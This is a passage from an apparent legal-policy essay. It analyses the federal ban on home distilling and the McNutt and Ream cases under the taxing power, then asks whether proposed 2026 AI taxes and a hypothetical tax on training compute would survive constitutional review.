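The historical record supports the ban less clearly than Kethledge suggested. He placed Garfield's remarks in the debate on the 1868 act, but Garfield made them in 1866. The committee's estimate that seven-eighths of spirits escaped the tax described fraud "under the present law", which already banned stills in dwelling houses. The estimate shows why Congress wanted stronger enforcement in 1868, but it also suggests that the ban had accomplished little in its first months.

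Nobody in the case showed how much tax the ban protects today. According to Mathis, the latest conviction under the ban that Ream could identify was more than 50 years old. Ream also claimed that the Treasury had sent warning letters to 8,136 other home distillers. Kethledge suggested that there were few prosecutions because the threat of prison worked, and that may be right.

### Can a ban on a taxed activity raise revenue?

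The ban can raise revenue. Suppose hobbyists would make 10,000 proof gallons a year if Congress let them, and would pay tax on a tenth of that. The Treasury would collect $13,500. If the ban stopped them all and they bought 3,000 proof gallons of taxed liquor instead, the Treasury would collect $40,500. The ban raises revenue whenever the share of home-made liquor that people replace with taxed liquor exceeds the share they would have paid tax on. Jones was therefore wrong to treat a loss of revenue as certain.

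But the example assumes that everyone obeys the ban. People who would risk prison to evade the tax might also risk it to keep a still at home. Those who obey the ban are more likely to be people like Ream, who say they would pay the tax. The registration rule already lets an officer act against a hidden still without proving that anyone evaded the tax. So the ban probably adds the most protection against people who would register a home still and then understate its output, since the difficulty of inspecting homes matters most for them.

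The Justice Department argued instead in its petition that Jones had counted only the people who would give up distilling and had ignored those who would move their stills to a lawful place. It pointed out that some people would also give up distilling to avoid registering, yet that does not make registration invalid. In the department's view, a court should ask whether obeying a rule makes the tax easier to collect, and let Congress judge whether the gain outweighs any lost revenue.

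This is a good answer to the claim that a supporting rule may never reduce the taxed activity, but it fits the commercial distillers of 1868 better than today's hobbyists. A distiller selling rum from a cellar could rent a workshop, but people making a few gallons for friends usually would not. Ream could not even use his brewery, because the law also bans stills where people make beer.

Much therefore depends on whether a judge treats the relevant activity as distilling in general, which favors the government, or distilling at home, which favors the hobbyists. The law sets a condition on distilling in general, because people may distill elsewhere, but it completely bans distilling at home.

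Congress also tolerates similar risks. Federal law lets people make beer and wine at home, even though it taxes commercial producers of both. The government also lets McNutt run a fuel still near his house, and that still uses virtually the same process as a whiskey still. These facts suggest that the Treasury could manage without a total ban, but they do not settle the case, because the Supreme Court has since 1819 allowed Congress to choose means that are useful but not indispensable.

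### The narcotics cases are missing from the argument

Both sides have instead argued about the lamp oil case of 1869. Jones thought the home distilling ban resembled the oil ban. The Justice Department replied that Congress had not taxed the forbidden oil, and that Chief Justice Chase had distinguished the rules for distillers from the oil ban.

Jones wrote that the home distilling case, like the lamp oil case, concerned goods on which "no tax is imposed", but the government is right that the federal tax applies to whiskey from a home still as soon as the whiskey exists. The lamp oil case does weaken Kethledge's argument that the ban raises revenue by moving drinkers from home whiskey to store whiskey. Chase had rejected a similar argument about moving customers to taxed oils because the benefit was too remote and uncertain. Kethledge could answer that Congress taxes both kinds of whiskey.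 His argument about inspecting homes is safer because it does not depend on what people buy instead.

Neither appeals court mentioned *Doremus*, *Linder* or *Nigro* in its opinion, and the government did not mention them in its petition. They are also absent from the two briefs that the government and Ream filed in the Supreme Court after Ream asked it to hear his case. This is surprising, because those decisions deal directly with rules that forbid some dealings in a taxed product to protect the tax.

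*Nigro* would help the government most. By upholding the order-form rule, the Court let Congress give up any tax on nonmedical sales so that the tax on the medical trade would be easier to collect. Congress did something close to this with home distilling, and Chief Justice Taft himself compared the narcotics tax with the liquor tax. The hobbyists could answer that the morphine already existed when Nigro sold it, while the home distilling ban prevents anyone from making the whiskey. That difference is real, but in both cases the government forbade dealings it could have taxed.

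The hobbyists could use *Linder* to argue that a total ban is more drastic than collection requires. McReynolds refused to assume that Ida Casey would resell her four tablets, and a court could likewise refuse to assume that Ream would evade the tax. But the comparison is limited, because McReynolds was interpreting a vague exception for medical practice, while the home distilling ban is clear. He also worried that Congress was using a tax to control medicine. The distilling rules are much more plausibly about revenue, and in 1884 the Supreme Court said that Congress had adopted them with "one purpose only", to secure the liquor tax.

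The ban probably passes the test in *Linder*. The government can identify who owes the tax, how that person might avoid paying, and how keeping stills out of homes would make this harder. The weakest point in the government's case is the lack of current evidence that registration and inspection would not be enough.

### What the Supreme Court will decide

The government first asked all the active judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. The Department of Justice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) stressed that the panel's decision now conflicted with *Ream*, in which the Sixth Circuit had upheld the ban because it helped officials inspect distilleries. The Fifth Circuit refused on June 9, and no judge publicly dissented.

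The government petitioned the Supreme Court on August 14, 2026, and on October 19 the Court agreed to hear *McNutt*. It will decide whether the ban on producing spirits in particular locations, including "in any dwelling house" or a connected shed, yard or enclosure, is "necessary and proper for carrying into execution" Congress's power to lay and collect taxes. The Supreme Court's docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), lists January 13, 2027 as the due date for the hobbyists' main brief. At the end of November, it listed no date for oral argument. If the Court hears the case this term, it will probably decide it by early July 2027.

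Ream had filed his own petition on July 20. In its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), the Department of Justice asked the Court to hold his case until it decides *McNutt*. It argued that McNutt has more secure standing because he owned a still and had received a warning letter, while Ream had neither. The justices were due to consider both petitions on October 16. The Supreme Court's docket for Ream's case, *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026), still showed no order in late November, so the Court is probably holding the case.

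### Why the commerce power may stay out of the case

The commerce power is the obvious alternative basis for the ban. Under *Gonzales v. Raich*, the Supreme Court's 2005 medical marijuana decision, that power might cover even whiskey people make for themselves. Government lawyers argued this in the district courts in both cases. They dropped the argument on appeal in *McNutt*, so Jones treated it as forfeited, and they no longer make it in *Ream*.

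Ream wanted the Court to consider both powers and to overrule or clarify *Raich*. In his *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), he accused the government of dropping its Commerce Clause argument to protect *Raich* from review, and pointed out that it had not promised to drop the argument for good. The government may just think its tax argument is stronger. The Court took the government's petition, which asks only about the taxing power.

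The ban might therefore return even if the hobbyists win. The law professor Ilya Somin, in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, agrees with the result in *McNutt* but thinks the ban could survive under the commerce power. If the Supreme Court sent *Ream* back to the Sixth Circuit, the government could try to revive the commerce power argument there. Congress could also pass a new ban explicitly based on its power over commerce.

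The Court may not be able to keep the taxing and commerce powers entirely separate, because *Raich* also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause. Ream notes that in 2010 the Court cited *Raich* for the standard for what counts as "necessary". If the Court adopted a stricter standard for taxes, challengers would soon ask judges to apply it to regulations of commerce.

### Three possible outcomes

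The government would win broadly if the Court held that Congress may adopt any reasonable rule for making or handling a taxed product. In its petition, the Justice Department says a rule need only be "rationally related, or at most 'plainly adapted'" to collecting the tax. Judges would then uphold a supporting rule if Congress could reasonably think it reduced evasion, without requiring much evidence. Justice Day took a similar approach in *Doremus*. *Linder* would still matter for rules with no believable connection to revenue, but competent drafters would rarely write one.

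The Court could instead uphold the ban because of its history, as Kethledge did. Congress would then need evidence of evasion before it banned part of a taxed activity, and perhaps evidence that milder rules had failed. Old taxes on liquor and tobacco would easily meet this standard. A new tax on computing power would start with no record of evasion, so Congress would do better to begin with registration and reports.

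The Court could rule for the hobbyists by holding that Congress may set conditions on a taxed activity but may not forbid it to protect the tax. The Court would not need to adopt Jones's broader statements, and ordinary rules on records, labels and inspection would remain valid. But the Court would have to explain how the distilling ban differs from the narcotics order forms in *Nigro*, or else limit that case.

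The table shows how each outcome would likely affect four kinds of supporting rule, assuming Congress can rely only on the taxing power.

| Supporting rule | Broad government win | Government win based on history | Win for the hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers must register and report taxable activity | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Nobody may carry on the activity in places that are hard to inspect, after long evasion of the tax | Valid | Valid | Probably invalid |
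| The same ban under a new tax, with no record of evasion | Probably valid | Probably invalid | Probably invalid |
| Taxpayers must meet a safety standard that does not help collection | Probably invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

Even if the hobbyists win, home distillers will still need permits and owe the tax. Congress could also keep the rules on keys, signs and nighttime entry, which few families would accept in their homes. Courts would then have to decide when conditions on a taxed activity are so burdensome that they amount to a ban.

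## AI taxes proposed or charged in 2025 and 2026

Any tax Congress places on AI will have to meet whatever standard the Supreme Court sets in the home distilling case for rules that support a tax. Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes during 2026, and President Trump had already arranged a levy on chip sales without asking Congress. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt University catalogue, lists 25 options aimed at data centers, chips, data and AI companies, though none is named for training compute. The main bills would tax electricity, sales or, in one case, ownership of the companies.

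### The Sanders bill: half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced S. 4825 on June 18, 2026. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 4825* (2026). The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would add an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity" to the Internal Revenue Code.

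A company would owe the tax if it and its affiliates took in more than $200 million a year from AI businesses. The bill covers companies that run AI data centers, make chips for them, build advanced robots or provide "AI services", though news reports have described it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer couldn't lower its total by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

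At the rental price assumed earlier, two dollars per chip-hour, 10^25 operations would cost only about $14 million, so the receipts threshold would exclude many companies that the compute threshold would not. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year to account for improvements in training methods, so the definition would keep covering models of roughly the same ability.

A covered company would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of it. A company with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, reducing a founder's 20 percent stake to 10 percent. The company would lose no cash, so its existing owners would bear the whole cost. Each time it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

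A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for cause. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as the government's shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

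The penalty for underpayment is also in shares, with the tax recalculated at 60 percent instead of 50. The drafting seems faulty, because the bill adds the recalculated amount to the original tax and subtracts only what the company has already paid. Under a literal reading, a company with 100 million shares that paid nothing would owe 250 million new ones, which would give the Treasury about 71 percent of the company. Failing to file a return would cost another $1 million. Businesses that bought large amounts of AI hardware or services would have to report their suppliers to the Treasury, an ordinary supporting rule that helps identify who owes the tax.

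The separation rule is much less ordinary. Within 90 days, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make each covered company give up every business outside AI. The company could not finance a non-AI business, share directors with one, enter a joint venture with one or belong to an owner that had one. Google's and Microsoft's AI operations would have to become independent companies. The rule does help limit the tax to AI, because without it the Treasury would also receive half of Google's search business. But a ban on joint ventures does little to help measure or collect the tax.

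### Is it a tax?

There is a respectable case that the bill's payment in shares is a tax. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that governments have collected taxes in goods instead of money for most of history. Under the bill, liability does not depend on what a company knew or intended, and nobody has to stop training models. In the health insurance case, Chief Justice Roberts judged a payment by how it worked, not by its name, so a payment in shares is not automatically disqualified.

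But Wamhoff and colleagues also note that Congress has never used its taxing power to take part ownership of a company, and the bill has several features that are hard to explain as taxation. The first is the control it would give the government. If Congress wanted only revenue, it could take shares without votes or have the commission maximize their value, but the commission's goals are mostly those of a regulator.

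The charge also depends little on the amount of taxed activity. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of itself, however many large models it had trained. Chief Justice Taft made a similar objection to the child labor tax. The bill's findings also accuse "a small number of oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" creative work, which a judge could cite as evidence that the charge is meant to punish.

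Revenue is another difficulty. Wamhoff and colleagues report estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and could pay every American roughly $1,000 in its first year by distributing 5 percent of its value. That would take about $350 billion a year. The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate the money but does not require the fund to sell any shares, so much of the cash would have to come from dividends, and many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

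The tax label also matters because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. This issue did not arise in the narcotics cases. Congress could regulate large AI companies under the commerce power, but if it used that power to take the same shares, it would have to pay about $7 trillion for them.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it took under a federal program, which had ordered growers to hand over 47 percent of a year's crop. That program was not a tax, so the case does not settle the question, but it shows that judges are suspicious when the government takes a share of the property itself. The shareholders could also argue that the levy is a tax on property as such, and therefore a direct tax that Congress failed to apportion. A court might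 still uphold the bill as an excise if it followed the margarine decision strictly, but it would more likely see the bill as a forced transfer of ownership.

### Taxes on electricity, tokens and receipts

The other leading proposals look much more like taxes.

| Sponsor | Base | Rate | Expected revenue | Stated aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Ownership of companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | New shares until the Treasury holds 50% | Fund of about $7 trillion | Share AI wealth and give the public a say | S. 4825, introduced June 18, 2026 |
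| Salinas | Electricity used by data centers over 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year | Pay for housing, conservation, cleanup and infrastructure | H.R. 10102, introduced August 13, 2026 |
| Casar | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever yields more tax | 2% or 3% at first, rising with unemployment | No estimate in the announcement | Slow job losses and fund new jobs | H.R. 10044, introduced August 6, 2026 |
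| Wyden | Gross receipts of data center operators | "Low single-digit" percentage in the August plan | No estimate in the August plan | Help workers and communities | Draft text released October 23, 2026 |
| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Not specified | Not specified | Share AI's gains with families | Proposed in an article, May 27, 2026 |

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, wrote the simplest of the bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026). It divides the tax revenue equally among five federal funds and adds no supporting rules. It applies to any large data center, including one that stores bank records or streams films. If each chip in the training run described earlier drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would use about 34 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $340,000. That is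 less than 1 percent of the $48 million rental cost, so the tax would hardly discourage training.

The revenue estimate reported in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* implies that data centers use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave the same figure for 2023, before much of the current building boom, so the tax would probably raise more than estimated. The tax covers power generated on site as well as power from the grid, according to Capitol Releases. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that utilities do not monitor on-site power, so the Treasury would need another way to measure it. The bill imposes the tax "on each data center" but does not specify whether the owner or the operator has to pay.

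The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax the use of AI models. The House sent it to its labor and tax committees. When unemployment is 5 percent or less, an AI company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would then owe at least $300 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use.

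Each AI company decides how to divide text into tokens, so the same request can produce different token counts on different models. Casar told the New York Times, in *The A.I. Token Tax*, that the double base, which taxes the higher amount, would keep companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token.

Some companies run models that anyone can download, so no AI company bills them for tokens. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut labor costs. The Treasury would then have to determine why the company installed the software, and an employer that hired fewer people afterward could say the reason was weak sales.

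Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, would tax data center operators on their gross receipts. The main difficulty is that a company training models in its own data center has no receipts from that work. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would therefore assign the largest operators and customers a minimum amount of receipts based on cost. If a year's share of the buildings and chips cost $3 billion, running costs were $1 billion and the profit markup was 20 percent, the operator would owe tax on at least $4.8 billion, or $96 million at a rate of 2 percent.

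Of the five proposals, this one would come closest to a tax on large training runs, although it would also cover all the other work in the building. For all but the largest operators, the tax would shrink in proportion to equipment installed before 2024. Small company computer rooms would generally be exempt. The staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, but would tax services that data centers in space provide to those customers.

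In October, Wyden released a draft tax bill and a separate bill on unemployment benefits (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The tax draft would also end several tax breaks for data centers, including immediate deductions for the full cost of equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal is much less developed. In an article for *Time*, quoted by Fox Business in *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*, she wrote only that the tax should be "reasonable" and that bigger data centers should pay more.

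A bill from Senator Mark Kelly is meant to put a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) noticed. Kilobytes measure the size of data rather than the amount of processing, and a computer may perform ten operations or ten trillion on the same 10 kilobytes.

Republicans have been less supportive of these taxes. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who worries that a tax would send AI development elsewhere. But Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad".

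### The levy on chip sales to China

The Trump administration negotiated a charge on AI chip sales without waiting for Congress. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of certain AI chips made by Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and in July it said it would allow them. According to the Tax Policy Center, Nvidia's chief executive agreed with President Trump on August 6 to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement also covered AMD, and one Wall Street firm expected it to bring in about $2 billion.

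Neither the companies nor the administration called this a tax, and they had good reason not to. Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The clause binds Congress as well as the president. Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted this rule because they feared a northern majority would tax their tobacco and rice.

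The administration could defend the payments as voluntary, but the companies could not sell without licenses, and Trump described the payment as his price for approving the sales. It could also defend them as user fees, which the Export Clause allows, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the port. Fifteen percent of chip revenue is even less related to the cost of processing a license, and federal export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. The companies had the clearest injury to sue over, but they had agreed to pay.

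In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. The next month he imposed the charge as a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Taiwanese factories make these chips, and the new export rules required testing in the United States before the chips went on to China. The government could therefore charge for them as imports, which the Export Clause does not cover. Chips bound for American data centers were exempt, so the tariff worked much like a tax on chip exports.

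Congress could tax computing without violating the Constitution's ban on export taxes. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on making "filled cheese", in which cheaper fats replaced the butterfat, even when the maker had a contract to export it. The tax applied to all filled cheese, whether or not it was exported. A tax on every training run should likewise be constitutional even if the developer sold the model abroad, but a tax charged only on exported chips would not be.

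The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* makes it very unlikely that a president could impose a compute tax without Congress. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency. The Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs.

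Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives the taxing power to Congress. He reasoned that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. He also noted that the 1977 law covers exports, so the government's reading would have let the president tax them, which the Constitution forbids. The case differed from those since 1914 in which defendants had asked whether Congress could use a tax to regulate, because here the president had tried to impose a tax through a power to regulate.

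The ruling left in place tariffs under other laws, including the 1962 national security law that Trump used for the chip tariff. But that law concerns imports and would not cover operations performed in a data center in Texas. A tax on training would need an act of Congress.

### Would a tax on computing work?

Economists disagree more about whether such taxes are worth having than about whether the bills are legal. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) uses a distinction drawn by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood between taxing the stock of chips and data centers and taxing the flow of what they produce, such as tokens or images. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing the flow, but would exempt sales to businesses. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

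The exemption matters because most computing is an input to something else. A drug company that paid tax on its AI use would pass some of the cost on to patients, and it might choose a worse research method to avoid the tax. Taxing only the final sale avoids both problems. Albrecht replies that exempting businesses leaves an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

A tax on training is hard to classify under this scheme. It applies to using chips, not owning them, but training produces a model that the developer will use for months or years. That makes training an investment in economic terms, so Albrecht's objections to taxing the stock mostly apply. He argues that taxing capital discourages investment and that workers bear some of the cost through lower wages.

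These are good reasons not to use training as a general source of revenue. They are weaker against a tax meant to reduce dangerous training, because such a tax can help if it makes developers pay for harm they would otherwise impose on others. Albrecht thinks computing may instead bring benefits to others that would justify a subsidy, though he is skeptical of such arguments in general, since people can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. He estimates neither the benefits nor the harms, so he leaves the safety question open.

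Congress may also want an AI tax both to raise revenue and to slow AI down, but these goals conflict. In the Tax Policy Center post *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel observe that a tax will raise little money if it sharply reduces AI use. They add that a tax on training compute would raise less as training became more efficient. To raise revenue, they prefer heavier taxes on income from capital, where they expect much of AI's gains to go.

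Raising revenue and reducing training conflict at some tax rates but not all. If there were 100 training runs like the one described earlier, a tax of $3.5 million per run that stopped five of them would raise $332.5 million from the other 95. A tax of $350 million per run that stopped 99 would raise $350 million from the one that remained. Up to some point, a higher rate can both raise more money and stop more training. The revenue disappears only beyond that point.

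*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, send investment abroad and do little to protect the tax base, and that AI is unlikely to cause the mass unemployment the tax is meant to address. It calculates that labor's share of national income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. The comparison is a fair answer to people who think the tax base is already eroding, but it assumes that AI will affect wages much as earlier machines did.

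The objection that a tax would push investment abroad also applies to a safety tax. If developers moved their training to the United Arab Emirates or Brazil, the Treasury would lose the revenue and American officials could no longer monitor the training. ITIF goes too far in claiming that a tax would only redirect AI development, since new data centers take time to build and a developer would not move for a tax smaller than the cost of moving. So a tax of 7 percent of the chip rental bill might move few training runs, while a tax of seven times the bill would give every developer a reason to leave.

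Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, are more open to such taxes. They argue that taxes can correct harmful activity, spread its costs and gains more fairly, and pay for the government's capacity to regulate, provided that lawmakers match each tax to a particular harm. By that standard, Salinas's tax on electricity fits the strain that data centers put on the power grid, and Casar's tax on AI sales is at least somewhat connected to lost jobs. Neither tax would distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one that used the same electricity or earned the same revenue. A tax on training operations would track danger somewhat better, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models, but it would charge careful and reckless developers the same amount for runs of the same size.

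## A federal tax on training compute, tested against the cases

None of the main AI tax bills would tax training operations, so this section tests a hypothetical tax against the cases. Suppose Congress charged developers $1 for every 10^18 operations in any training run of 10^26 operations or more. A developer would owe $100 million for a run of exactly 10^26 operations and nothing for a slightly smaller one.

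### How heavy would the tax be?

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest publicly known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The tax on that run would be $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, so the tax would roughly double the cost. These figures are uncertain because xAI's public statements about the run are vague.

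Newer models are probably larger. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations, which would mean a tax of $1 billion. The commenter inferred this from the electric power that AI companies had in late 2025, not from anything Anthropic disclosed. In Epoch's estimates through July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

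The tax would raise costs by a larger percentage for developers who use their chips efficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in ordinary training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^18 operations cost about $1.20 to $5.60, so a $1 tax on them would raise that cost by 18 to 83 percent.

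Cheaper computing would also make the tax heavier. If the cost of an operation halved and Congress left the rate alone, a tax equal to the cost of a run would become twice the cost. (Inflation had the opposite effect on the $200 firearms tax, making it lighter.) Congress would have to keep lowering the rate to keep a moderate tax from becoming severe.

Large developers could still afford the $1 rate. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $1 billion tax would equal about a tenth of that amount. Most research computing goes into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese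 developers.

Congress would therefore have to define a training run carefully. If it taxed only models that developers release, a company could privately train a huge model and use its output to train a smaller, untaxed one. If it taxed each stage separately, a company could stop at 6 × 10^25 operations, start a new "run" from the saved model, and do another 6 × 10^25 without owing the $120 million. The statute should count every operation that shaped the model's parameters, but tax each operation only once.

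Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every kind of training could discourage smaller companies from adapting existing models to their own needs. A company that used 10^21 operations to adapt a taxed model would owe $1,000, and Congress could reasonably waive a tax that small.

They also call compute thresholds brittle, because developers can restructure around the cutoff. A developer planning a run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations would save $101 million in tax by trimming slightly more than 1 percent of it. Congress could remove that jump in tax by taxing only the operations above 10^26, but it would then give up $100 million in revenue on every taxed run.

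The first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. If all 30 had owed the minimum, the Treasury would have collected $3 billion.

### Three versions of the charge

A charge of $1 per 10^18 operations should survive as a tax. It rises with the amount of training, does not depend on what the developer knew or intended, and leaves anyone who pays free to train. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could collect it without another agency. It would double the cost of a run, which is proportionally no more than the cigarette taxes Chief Justice Roberts pointed to. Those make up more than half the price of cigarettes, so they more than double what cigarettes would otherwise cost.

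A challenger could cite the threshold as evidence that Congress wanted to regulate AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such thresholds as a way to "identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny", which is a regulatory purpose rather than a revenue-raising one. But since the margarine case, the Supreme Court has generally refused to strike down an ordinary excise because of Congress's motive for enacting it.

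If Congress wanted to stop large runs, it could charge $100 per 10^18 operations instead. A developer would then owe $10 billion for a run of 10^26 operations, about as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in a quarter. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the developer would owe $50 billion, about a hundred times what that run cost. Nearly every developer would stop just short of the threshold.

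The government's best precedent would be *Sanchez*, which upheld a $100 tax rate on marijuana that apparently no unregistered buyer ever tried to pay in advance. Chief Justice Taft had also suggested in the child labor case that a heavy excise on a commodity might not count as a penalty. Against the tax, Roberts left open how high a tax may go, and the four joint dissenters in the health insurance case accepted that a very heavy "tax" may really be a penalty. Cooter and Siegel's test would make the compute tax a penalty, because Congress could expect only that large training runs would stop.

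The $100 rate is therefore doubtful. Congress could improve its chances by choosing a rate that some developers would probably pay, perhaps $5, and publishing an official forecast of the revenue.

Congress could also keep the $1 rate but waive the tax for developers whose models pass a government safety evaluation. Faivre and Cen discuss exemptions of this kind, under which a tax "falls more heavily on systems that fail to meet a public standard". A judge could see a tax with this waiver as the arrangement Taft rejected, a code of conduct with a charge for departing from it. It also resembles the grain futures tax that the Court struck down the same day, which traders could avoid by using an approved exchange.

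The government would answer that Congress also waived the health insurance payment for people who did what it wanted and got insurance. Congress has long given tax credits for purchases such as solar panels, and taxpayers who don't get the credits aren't usually thought to be paying a fine. But the IRS could check from a form whether someone had insurance, whereas officials would have to judge whether a model was safe enough, and could keep changing the standard. The more detailed the standard became, the more the tax would look like a fine for failing it. The waiver is doubtful at the $1 rate, and a court would probably strike it down at the $100 rate.

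A credit for the cost of testing would be safer. If a developer owed $500 million in tax and spent $20 million on outside safety tests, Congress could take $20 million off its tax whatever the tests found. Developers would have a reason to test, and nobody would pay more because a model failed.

The table scores the three versions as if Congress could rely only on the taxing power.

| Feature | $1 per 10^18 operations | $100 per 10^18 operations | $1, waived if the model passes a safety evaluation |
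|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on a run of 10^26 | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 million or nothing |
| Size of the burden | Tax: at most about the cost of a run like Grok 4 | Penalty: about a hundred times that cost | Tax: same as the $1 rate |
| Link to the amount of training | Tax: rises with each operation above the threshold | Tax: same | Mixed: also depends on the evaluation |
| Knowledge or intent | Tax: irrelevant | Tax: irrelevant | Tax: irrelevant, unless evaluators judge the developer's care |
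| Enforcing agency | Tax: the IRS alone | Tax: the IRS alone | Penalty: safety officials decide who pays |
| Lawful choice to pay | Tax: anyone may train after paying | Doubtful: lawful, but almost nobody could afford it | Tax: if a developer may use a model that fails |
| Revenue | Tax: probably billions of dollars | Doubtful: perhaps none | Mixed: falls as more models pass |
| Likely result | Safe | Doubtful | Doubtful |

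### Which supporting rules would survive?

The tax would depend on how many operations a developer performed, so requirements to file returns and keep records are the safest rules to add. Suppose a data center's bills showed that a developer had used 100 million chip-hours. With the chips and speeds that Denain and Wu assume, the developer could have performed anywhere from 5.3 × 10^25 operations, which would be exempt, to 1.25 × 10^26, on which it would owe $125 million. To determine the actual number, an auditor would need logs of how hard the chips worked, or the size of the model and its training data.

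The monthly returns and order forms under the Harrison Act served the same purpose. A developer's best reply would be that some of the questions had nothing to do with the count. The number of tokens in the training data helps an auditor check the total, but a list of the books in that data does not.

Registering large computing clusters also has good support. In *Sonzinsky*, the Supreme Court thought that registering firearms dealers obviously helped to collect their tax. With a register of clusters, the Treasury would know where someone could perform a taxable run. A developer would need about 29,000 of the chips from the earlier example, which perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. Requiring registration of clusters of 10,000 chips or more would still be reasonable, since a developer might combine several clusters or train for longer.

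The best reply would be that Congress had set the size threshold too low. A cluster of 500 such chips would take nearly 16 years to reach 10^26. Like the silencer hobbyists in Texas, its owner could object that the rule mostly covered people who would never owe the tax. A low threshold would be legally doubtful, and even a sensible one would lose its basis in the taxing power if Congress cut the tax to zero.

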